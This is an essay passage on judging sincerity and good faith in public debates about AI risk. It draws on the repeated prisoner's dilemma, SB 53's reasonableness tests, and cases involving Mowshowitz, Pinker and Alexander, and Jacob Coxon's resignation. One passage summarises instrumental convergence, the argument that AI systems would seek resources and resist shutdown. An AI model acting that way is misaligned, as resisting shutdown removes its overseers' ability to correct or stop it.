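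The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated game, and a strategy called tit for tat won. It came from Anatol Rapoport, whose rules for fair criticism Dennett recommends. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains why nobody can exploit it for long. An opponent who defects once gets 5 points while tit for tat gets 0. To restore cooperation, the opponent must then cooperate in a round when tit for tat defects, which reverses those payoffs. Tit for tat cooperates again in the next round.

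Tit for tat works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose Ana and Ben both use it, and Ben misreads Ana's clumsy summary of his view as a deliberate distortion. He retaliates in the next round, while Ana, who thinks all is well, cooperates. In the round after that, she retaliates and he cooperates, because each copies the other's last move. They keep taking turns to defect, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second mistake may end the feud, or it may leave both defecting every round for 1 point each.

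### Why the generous version forgives one time in three

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a remedy in 1992 called generous tit for tat. It always answers cooperation with cooperation, and it forgives each defection with some probability. A higher probability ends feuds sooner, but if it is too high, opponents can profit by defecting.

Suppose Ben uses this strategy, and Ana considers defecting once and then cooperating again. She gains 2 points immediately, because she gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round she cooperates. She gets 3 if Ben forgives her and 0 if he retaliates, so she can expect 3q, which is 3 − 3q less than she would otherwise have had. After that Ben cooperates again, because she has just done so. Her defection brings no profit as long as the loss is at least as big as the gain:

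3 − 3q ≥ 2, which is the same as q ≤ 1/3.

Ana could also defect every time. She would get 5 when Ben forgave her and 1 when he didn't, averaging 1 + 4q. That is no better than 3 if q is at most 1/2, so the limit of 1/3 is stricter. Ben can therefore forgive one defection in three without making defection profitable, provided that Ana cares about later rounds as much as the present one. If both play this way, a single mistake leads on average to only two retaliations before both cooperate again.

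Ben's forgiveness is harder to exploit because Ana can't predict which defections he will forgive. The strategy tit for two tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so an opponent can defect every other round and average 4 points. A rule that allowed everyone one free lie would have the same flaw.

According to *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016), generous tit for tat loses in evolutionary competition to "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its last move after scoring 5 or 3 and changes it after scoring 1 or 0. Two players using this strategy return to cooperating within two rounds of a single mistake. But a player who uses it to exploit someone who never retaliates will keep doing so, which makes the strategy a poor model for public argument.

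*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) studies a version of the game in which players take turns, as people exchanging open letters do. It finds that forgiveness is essential when players make mistakes. But others can exploit forgiveness if cooperation isn't valuable enough, and it does badly in a population that exploiters already dominate. The case for starting with trust therefore depends on who else is in the debate.

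### Audiences, groups and ambiguous moves

An audience changes the payoffs. If applause raised the reward for distorting an opponent's view from 5 to 5.5, Ana would gain 2.5 points by defecting, and Ben could forgive at most one defection in six without making it worthwhile for her to defect. If the reward rose to 6, he could not forgive any. A commentator who wins followers by misrepresenting people may also lose nothing when those people stop trusting him, because he was never talking to them.

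In the game, two players each respond to what the other has done, but in public debates people often punish one member of a camp for what another did. An investor whom one campaigner has called a murderer may answer the next campaigner with contempt, which that campaigner will see as an unprovoked attack. Tit for tat between groups can start feuds between people who have never wronged each other.

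Moves are also much clearer in the game than in a debate. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat* assumes that players sometimes make the wrong move but know exactly what payoff they received, so after a mistake both can tell who defected first. When Ben misreads Ana's summary, they disagree about who started it, and Ana can't apologise for something she doesn't know she did. Sarcasm, selective quotation and sharing someone else's post can all be read in more than one way.

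Nobody should therefore take the figure of one in three as advice about real arguments. But a person who retaliates against every apparent offence will sometimes start a feud over nothing, while one who overlooks every offence invites more. Many apparent offences in public debate are innocent, so people should check whether an offence was real before they withdraw good faith.

### Grounds for withdrawing good faith

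One possible ground for withdrawing good faith is that someone repeats a false claim after a clear correction. In September 2026 people attacked Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who had warned that humanity might not survive the next five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that some of them had lied about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic, and that the false figure possibly came from an inaccurate profile written by an AI. Someone who repeated the figure the next day might not have seen the correction, or might have trusted the profile more. An accuser should first check that the person read and understood the correction. If the person replied to it, gave no reason to doubt it and then made the same claim to a new audience, honest error is much less likely.

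A second ground for withdrawing good faith is that a speaker's private statements contradict their public ones, as Exxon's internal forecasts contradicted its public doubts about climate change. The innocent explanation is often that the speaker changed their mind, so it matters when each statement was made. The two statements may also be about different questions. An executive who privately expects a 10% chance of catastrophe within twenty years can sincerely tell reporters that the company's current model is safe. And if an engineer made the private remark and the head of the company made the public one, the two people may disagree.

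Concealed funding is the hardest of these grounds to judge. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting accounts that accused people worried about AI of running a paid influence campaign. He cites various signs of an industry push, but acknowledges that well-funded groups were also spreading warnings about AI. A company can promote a post without paying its author, though, and an author may not know who ultimately funds a sponsor. To justify withdrawing good faith, the accuser would need evidence that the speaker knew about the money and hid it from people who would want to know. Even then, the concealment shows deceit about the funding, but the speaker may still believe the argument.

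Withdrawing good faith means no longer relying on someone's word, though people can still read their arguments. What the person must do to regain trust should fit the offence, because a deceiver can easily write a polite message. For example, they could correct a false claim where they made it, or name a sponsor they had hidden. An accuser who says at the start what would restore trust gives the other person a reason to do it.

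### Honest belief and reasonable belief in law

Courts and regulators often need to know whether a belief was reasonable as well as honest. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses both tests. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who report dangers to the authorities. To be protected, the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The act protects employees whose reasonable fears turn out to be wrong, but not those whose sincere fears had no reasonable basis.

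The same law requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for any employee who "believes in good faith" that there is a danger or a violation. This weaker test makes sense because a mistaken internal report does less damage. SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so a company can't rely on the exception merely by proving that its executives believed what they said.

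Researchers who test AI systems without the developer's permission want protection too. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for safety research done in good faith. The US Justice Department has had a comparable policy for security researchers since 2022. Under it, prosecutors should decline to charge someone who accessed a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy covers both purpose and conduct, and conduct is much easier to check.

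Accusers could hold themselves to the standard that SB 53 sets for whistleblowers. However sure they were that an opponent was lying, they would need grounds that a reasonable person could accept. An accuser who had such grounds, and who withdrew the accusation if it proved mistaken, would have done nothing wrong. The exception for companies suggests that critics could more often make a different charge, that a statement was unreasonable, which requires no knowledge of what the speaker believed.

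### Mowshowitz and the All-In podcast

In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and fears it could kill everyone, responded to an episode of *All-In*, a podcast that David Sacks hosts with other technology investors. Congress was considering a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and Anthropic had lobbied against that provision. The hosts attacked Anthropic, effective altruists and people they called "doomers", whom they accused of seeking global control of AI.

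Mowshowitz judged the hosts' claims one at a time. When they suggested that AI companies talk about extinction and job losses to raise money, he called this "obvious bad faith". When they accused Anthropic and most effective altruists of advocating a pause, he wrote that he was very confident they knew it was false, because Amodei had publicly argued for keeping ahead of China and was trying to build transformational AI. He also accused Sacks of bad faith over a post claiming that events had disproved the doomers' belief that China would slow down if the United States did. The United States had not slowed down, so the belief remained untested.

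Yet he accepted that other errors were sincere. He thought the hosts were mostly being honest when they lumped together people worried about jobs, extinction and present harms, and that they seemed confused about what "existential risk" meant. He praised them for agreeing that the risk was real, and treated their forecasts about employment as an ordinary disagreement. He offered to talk to any of them in public, in private or on the podcast, even if they didn't intend to stop.

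Mowshowitz came close to the middle position by judging each claim separately and leaving his offer open. But he was more confident of deceit than the evidence justified. Amodei's essays show that the claim about a pause was wrong about Anthropic, but they don't show that the hosts had read them. Mowshowitz had answered Sacks in two earlier posts within a month, but Sacks may not have seen those either. Mowshowitz's logical objection about China is correct, but people often make that kind of error sincerely. He also called the attacks "unhinged" and told the hosts they were making a mockery of themselves, which would not have made them more willing to accept his invitation. By October Sacks was accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture.

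### Alexander and Pinker

The psychologist Steven Pinker was sceptical of AI doomsday scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged him on X to a public debate, writing that Pinker had done enough calling people like him "paranoid and preposterous". In another post he accused Pinker of making, or helping to spread, claims that people fear AI only because they are male and that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy.

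Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined the debate in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He argued that debates with an audience vote reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward clever put-downs and depend on who happens to attend. He had taken part in only one and had not found it edifying, although his side won. Like Alexander, he liked bets, but he thought people should bet on verifiable predictions rather than on which speaker persuades a crowd.

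Pinker apologised for any inadvertent offence and wrote that he admired Alexander immensely. He said he had never criticised or publicly disagreed with Alexander, let alone called him names. He stood by his view that most doomsday scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the one in which an AI told to make paperclips consumes human bodies for raw material. But he thought Alexander was taking criticism of an idea as criticism of himself, and that rationalists should keep the two apart. He also set out four arguments and invited a reply. The first was that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity that can grow until it becomes omniscience. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

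Good evidence supports Pinker's account of himself. Pinker (2021) publicly praised Alexander in *A typical essay by Scott Alexander is deeper, better reasoned, better referenced*, ranking such essays above 99% of opinion pieces in the mainstream media. His refusal to debate on a stage doesn't look like evasion either, since he had argued about AI in writing with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2022 and by email with the commentator Richard Hanania, as Hanania describes in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*.

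But Pinker has not always separated ideas from the people who hold them. *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), on the site Why Evolution Is True, includes an email in which he answered an attack by Torres, one of the two people who later coined the label TESCREAL. Pinker wrote that Torres was trying to make a career out of warning about AI, and that Pinker's book threatened that career. He then complained that Torres had not answered his arguments. C. S. Lewis would have wanted Pinker to refute Torres's claims before discussing Torres's motives.

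Alexander's complaint also covered other people's posts that Pinker had shared, so Alexander could still have a grievance even if Pinker is right that he never insulted him. People share posts for many reasons, and the two men may honestly disagree about what sharing one implies.

On 6 October, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, and said he had proposed one because duels are illegal. He felt a little bad that his challenge had led podcasters to pester Pinker, and he described Pinker's letter as reasonable and charitable. He answered the arguments first, which he called an obligation, and then turned to Pinker's honour.

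In answer to the first argument, Alexander wrote that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models had plainly been more intelligent than the last, and that nobody has a compelling reason to think progress will stop just short of human ability. He added that in people, rats and other animals, individuals or species that do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. Likewise, the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts. This is a strong reply to the claim that intelligence is too varied to compare, but it leaves open how much the need for experiments would slow even a very intelligent machine.

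Alexander also listed Pinker's forecasts. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing at simple problems, such as adding one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could do this. In 2023 he pointed out that models could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. By the time of Alexander's letter, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

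These forecasts were badly wrong, but they are weak grounds for withdrawing good faith. A forecast about the next model is a different claim from the last one, even when both rest on the same assumption. Alexander himself offered an innocent explanation, that Pinker was being stubborn. In the comments on the 2022 exchange *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, readers suggested another, that he might never have read about instrumental convergence. This is the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and try to avoid being shut down. Someone who had missed it could sincerely think that fear of AI depends on imagining machines with a human lust for dominance.

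"Dishonorable" need not mean insincere. Alexander's September posts accused Pinker of ridicule and personal attacks, and a sincere person can do both. Alexander had once thought such judgements were irrelevant. In a passage on the quotation page *Steven Pinker*, he tells readers disappointed by Pinker's remarks on AI to stop asking whether they respect Pinker and just evaluate his ideas.

Pinker (2026) replied on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a 52-minute read. He called Alexander a "blogger extraordinaire" and mocked the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI exterminates humanity, but fairly noted that its authors' median dates were later than 2027. Robbins (2026), writing in Rand's voice in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, observed that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. They disagreed about what kind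 of thing AI is, and about Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, which Pinker called "moods with decimal points". In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), a podcast episode released on 27 November, Pinker was still asking where such estimates come from. Alexander's accusation had not stopped either man from answering the other's arguments, though both were admired writers with large audiences and had plenty of reasons to continue.

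### Opponents, allies and written criteria

Critics of the middle position can object that people withdraw good faith from opponents sooner than from allies. For example, while defending the AI companies against the charge of hype, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had been playing down existential risk in public, in ways he knew they didn't believe. Misrepresenting one's beliefs is bad faith in the strict sense. He was critical of Anthropic, and noted that many people who shared his fears thought it had largely sold out, but he used the phrase "bad faith" only for the podcast hosts, whose views were further from his own.

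Some people treat their opponents better. Marcus regards talk of human extinction by 2030 as an absurd fantasy, and Coxon had warned of something close to it. Marcus still defended Coxon against false claims about his career and an unsupported charge that he was a Democratic operative. Marcus then separated what Coxon was in a position to know from what was speculation.

Written criteria might help other people to be as fair. Applying the three grounds for withdrawal to the cases above gives these results:

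| Conduct | Repeated after a clear correction | Contradicted private statements | Concealed funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast hosts say Anthropic wants a pause | Uncertain: they may not have seen a correction | No evidence | No evidence |
| OpenAI and Anthropic play down the danger | No evidence | Yes, if Mowshowitz is right about their beliefs | No evidence |
| Pinker doubts that AI will keep improving | Uncertain: the forecasts failed, but each was new | No evidence | No evidence |

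The criteria most strongly support withdrawing good faith from the two companies for playing down the danger. Mowshowitz didn't call that bad faith, and the podcast hosts accused the companies of the opposite, exaggerating the danger to raise money. Even the case against the companies for playing it down is incomplete, because it relies on Mowshowitz's word about what they believe. But a critic who had to fill in such a table would at least notice the gap between the evidence and the accusation.

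The criteria would not remove all bias. Someone still has to decide whether a correction was clear, and people tend to find corrections of their opponents clearer than corrections of their friends. It would help to agree on the criteria's wording before a dispute begins and to have someone from the other camp apply them. A careful deceiver could also learn the criteria and stay just within them. People mostly confide in those who agree with them, so they will usually have better evidence of private contradictions among their allies than among their opponents. Applying that criterion evenly would require a willingness to expose what a friend told them in confidence.

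## Can outsiders tell whether a speaker is sincere?

People who question an opponent's motives rarely have the opponent's private messages, so they usually have to judge from public words and actions, most of which are poor evidence. If an executive insists that she means what she says, listeners learn almost nothing, because a liar would insist on it too. An act is evidence of a motive only if people with that motive are more likely to do it than people without it.

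### How much one act can prove

Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of sincere people who warned about their employer's product would give up a large sum to leave, but only 3% of insincere people would. The ratio is 30/3, or 10, and an observer multiplies their starting odds by it. Two observers can therefore reason correctly from the same act and still disagree, because they started with different odds. One who started with even odds that the speaker was sincere should end at 10 to 1, or about 91% confidence. A more suspicious observer who started at 1 to 9 should end at 10 to 9, or about 53%.

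Acts that are much more likely from a sincere person than an insincere one are usually costly signals, meaning that they require a greater sacrifice from the insincere person. Anyone who resigns over a danger loses money, but a sincere person also gets to stop doing work that she thinks could kill people. Signing an open letter requires almost no sacrifice, so many people will sign one just to look responsible. Even a large sacrifice can be weak evidence if something makes up for it, as when someone gives up her shares and then earns as much from a book about her courage.

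With the same numbers, observers learn much less from people who stay. Since 70% of sincere people and 97% of insincere people would stay, the ratio for staying is about 0.72. An observer who began at 50% should still be about 42% confident that someone who stays is sincere. Andreessen's advice to watch what people do therefore works much better for people who leave AI companies than for those who stay.

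Nobody has measured these percentages for AI researchers, and an observer who chooses them freely can get any answer. But to choose them, the observer has to name the alternative explanation. That matters because the same act can be strong evidence against one alternative and useless against another.

### Jacob Coxon's lost equity

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on the main stage of training language models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but he did not call it fake. He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed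 it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

His best evidence for that was financial. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that employees had to stay for six before their shares vested, or became theirs to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. Coxon still had shares in OpenAI, but someone trying to raise their value would be unlikely to accuse the company of gambling with people's lives.

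A week later Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked on human-level AI, argued that the public had misunderstood the story. In the popular version, a programmer took a fresh look at what he was building and quit out of fear. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, maintains that Coxon belonged to an organised movement before he joined either company. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022, according to a research group's reading of the filings, he received $20,159 from a scholarship programme of Good Ventures, the foundation that funds Open Philanthropy. Goertzel adds that 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, had for years encouraged bright young people to join the leading AI companies and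 change them from within.

Goertzel concedes that the grant figure is "online gossip", because the records no longer seem to be public. People also accept scholarships from funders whose views they don't share. Still, someone already worried about AI would be more likely than most people to have both a fellowship and a grant of this kind, so Goertzel's details, if right, are some evidence for his account. He also concedes that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

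The lost shares count against one explanation of Coxon's resignation much more than against the others. In this illustration, an observer begins by treating three explanations as equally likely:

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of quitting before the shares vest | Probability after he quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wanted to profit from Anthropic | 33.3% | 3% | 4.8% |
| His work there alarmed him | 33.3% | 30% | 47.6% |
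| He already feared AI when he joined | 33.3% | 30% | 47.6% |

Giving up the money nearly rules out a profit motive, but it doesn't help us choose between the other two explanations, because a committed campaigner might give it up as readily as a newly frightened engineer. Goertzel's details about Coxon's past do help us choose, but they make insincerity less likely. If Coxon feared AI in 2021, before any AI company paid him, he did not invent the fear for Anthropic's benefit.

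Goertzel's better point is about independence. Suppose two inspectors resign from a chemical plant and call it unsafe. One had no opinion about such plants before starting, and the other had campaigned against them for years. Both may be honest and right, but the campaigner might have said the same about a well-run plant, so the public learns less from him about this one. If Coxon joined Anthropic already convinced of the danger, his resignation is similarly weak evidence that he saw something there that would alarm a neutral person. Ten resignations by friends who had read the same essays would also be weaker evidence than ten by strangers.

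Independence matters less where other people can confirm what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. An employee who wanted to promote Anthropic might exaggerate how powerful its product will become, but would be unlikely to volunteer that the company has no plan to control it. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Paul Christiano, another well-known alignment researcher, also saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. But Christiano once worked with Amodei on safety at OpenAI, and people in such a small field influence one another, so their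 agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Goertzel suspects that Coxon's allies helped to orchestrate the publicity. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Fortune (2026) explained its spread by a change in the public mood. When Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, ChatGPT was five months old and there was no public backlash for him to build on. By 2026 US senators were talking openly about extinction. A planned campaign and a receptive public could each produce a huge audience, so we can't tell from the number of views which was responsible. Messages in which campaigners planned the announcement would be much better evidence of a campaign. Even those wouldn't show insincerity, because a person can carefully plan when to resign and still believe everything they say.

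Goertzel also complains that Coxon did not present himself as someone who came from the movement. Readers would have wanted to know about the scholarship. But leaving it out was deceitful only if Coxon wanted them to believe he had no such ties, and Goertzel cites no evidence about whether he did.

### Testing the claim of a corporate plot

Coxon also made a claim about his former employers that conflicts with the usual charge that they use fear to sell their products. In a longer version of his "marketing stunt" post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear elsewhere. A company that used fear to sell its product would presumably do the reverse. But this is one man's report of other people's conversations, and the charge deserves a broader test.

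In October 2026, Alexander considered the familiar charges that AI companies warn of extinction to hype their products, distract from present harms or capture regulation, and called all three "clearly false".

His main method is to look for people who give the same warnings without the same motive. If companies had invented the danger to raise their share prices, researchers without shares should be much less worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, or permanently and severely disempower it, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to be given more priority.

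The survey belongs to a series that Katja Grace has led, so earlier rounds can show whether the worry is new. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on the 2023 round, which covered 2,778 researchers and used three slightly different wordings of the extinction question. According to thezvi's *AI Impacts Survey*, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents thought the chance was at least 10%. The 2024 result is a little higher than most of that range, and the wording may account for part of the difference. The first round took place in 2016, before ChatGPT or Anthropic existed. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) mentions that the median researcher in that round already gave a 5% chance of an outcome such as extinction. Today's corporate warnings can't have caused a worry that researchers reported years earlier.

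But survey results depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event at Harvard a similar question. Their average estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers who answered the closest version of the question in 2023. The audience had chosen to come, and the researchers' survey was more than two years old, so the comparison can't show which group was right. But if worried researchers were more likely to answer a survey about the future of AI, the results would exaggerate the field's concern. Grace defends her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she says misunderstandings lead people to underestimate how robust they are.

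Alexander also goes slightly beyond his evidence when he says that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" as company staff, because a survey made up mostly of academics can't show how concerned company staff are. He doesn't really need that information, though. If the plot theory were true, outsiders would be fairly relaxed, and they aren't. Answering a survey requires no sacrifice, so it is not a costly signal, but respondents also have little to gain from pretending to be afraid. A more recent survey supports the same conclusion. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

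Alexander's individual cases are more mixed. He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, two sentences after reporting that Hinton had quit his job at Google. Hinton's departure still supports Alexander's argument, because Hinton kept warning about AI after he left. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, which doesn't fit the view that people voice fear about AI because they have a financial stake in it. But three famous researchers are a poor sample of the field, and critics could easily find worried executives and unworried academics.

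Alexander also lists people who left AI companies and kept warning. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit that works on alignment. Kokotajlo left in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Their actions are good evidence that some insiders are sincere. But the list can't show how common sincerity is among those who stay, because it includes only people who left and kept warning.

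His evidence about Amodei is stronger. A 62-page record from October 2013 shows Amodei discussing strategy with Yudkowsky and others who worried about superintelligence. At the time, he did not work in the technology industry, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said he worked mainly on safety and hoped rival organisations would cooperate as AI became more powerful. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO.

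Hedley's presentation is useful evidence because it was internal. Unlike Exxon's private forecasts, it matches the later public warnings, and someone insincere would have had little reason to fake concern in front of colleagues who didn't share it. By Hedley's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the plan would help the company raise money and win. Two leaders of the same company apparently had quite different priorities in the same years, so evidence that vindicates Amodei can't be applied to AI executives in general.

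A record from 2013 also cannot show why Amodei speaks about the danger now. He may have believed in it all along and later found that talking about it was good for business too. But the record makes it very unlikely that he invented the fear to sell Claude, which did not exist in 2013.

Finally, Alexander argues that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb." A company that tells governments its product might kill everyone risks a ban, so the warnings are a strange way to make money. But companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies, and a warning too vague to alarm governments might still impress investors.

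If the hype version is right, company leaders should also be exaggerating what their systems will soon be able to do, and people can check this. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had been much too cautious, AI experts somewhat too cautious, and company leaders a little too optimistic. Readers who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. The leaders' error was small, and either salesmanship or sincere enthusiasm may explain it. A good record on capabilities is also little evidence that the same people are right about extinction.

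None of this addresses a milder version of the regulatory capture charge, in which executives sincerely fear AI and still prefer the rules that suit them. The company with the best model might support a limit on how fast any company may train a better one. Its executives may fear the next model, and they may also want to stay ahead. Either motive would lead them to support the limit, so their support is almost no evidence for one over the other. Support from a company in third place would be stronger evidence of fear, because the limit would keep it behind its rivals. If the proposal were instead a pause that gave the third company time to catch up, the leader's support would be the stronger evidence. This is why some people doubted Musk's motives in 2023.

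The best evidence would come from cases in which safety and profit conflict. If a company backs an expensive rule when only its rivals must pay, but opposes the same rule once it has to pay too, observers can infer that cost matters to it. They can't infer that its executives made up the danger, because people who sincerely fear a danger can also want to spend less on protection against it.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

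The claim that companies talk about extinction to draw attention away from present harms raises two questions that need different evidence: whether such talk has that effect, and whether anyone intends it to. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, studied the effect in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in 2024.

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not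 affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

The extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen. Compared with the control group, they changed as follows:

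| Rating of AI's present harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Only the drop of 0.42 points looks like distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and when researchers test that many, some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual standard of significance, and it did not appear in the larger third study. The increase of 0.18 remained significant after the correction, so if anything, people in the first study who read about extinction became slightly more worried about present harms as well. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms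 than existential ones.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that ordinary readers can worry only so much, so that worrying about extinction leaves less concern for other risks. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes cautiously that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. But five headlines are far less exposure than years of news coverage, and the experiments measured opinions straight afterwards. They also didn't include legislators or foundations. A senator's staff can hold only so many hearings, and a funder who spends a million dollars on preventing extinction can't spend the same million on studying biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that Hoes and Gilardi's work leaves open questions about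 funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Showing distraction at that level means establishing several separate things, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the argument premise by premise. For example, a critic who claims that extinction talk distracts by increasing investment in AI has to show that investment rose, that the talk caused the rise, and that the extra investment takes attention from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. Experts also don't seem to treat extinction risk and present harms as rivals. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over several rounds in late 2025. The five risks they expected to do the most severe harm within five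 years included both dangerous capabilities and false information.

Evidence about whether talk of extinction distracts the public can't show why someone talks about it. A company could spread stories about extinction to distract the public and fail, and an executive who believed what she said could distract the public by accident. Hoes and Gilardi published their results in 2025, so executives who spoke of extinction in 2023 could not have known that it would probably fail to distract readers. Critics who accuse those executives of trying to distract the public need evidence of what they intended, such as a memo.

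### Johnston's study of the backlash

After Coxon resigned, people who worried about AI were accused of being part of a paid influence campaign. Tyler Johnston looked for a campaign among the accusers. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts that were spreading the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising the testing organisation METR. Others were ordinary policy arguments, such as the claim that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

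All nine lines of attack existed before September, and each became much more common immediately after the resignation. Johnston traces much of the activity to an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the AI industry, the White House or political operatives. The network includes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, two advocacy groups with links to the industry, and the *All-In* podcast. But he also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, including Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few of these commentators were on the left and dismissed the fears as industry hype.

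Johnston has a stake in the answer because he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, and the accusers were attacking people on his side. That is a reason to check how he selected the posts. He searched for a particular narrative and then studied the accounts that promoted it, so his figures can't show what share of all criticism of AI safety came from the industry. He also doesn't appear to have run the same searches on accounts that praised Coxon, though those accounts would surely have become busier in the same week.

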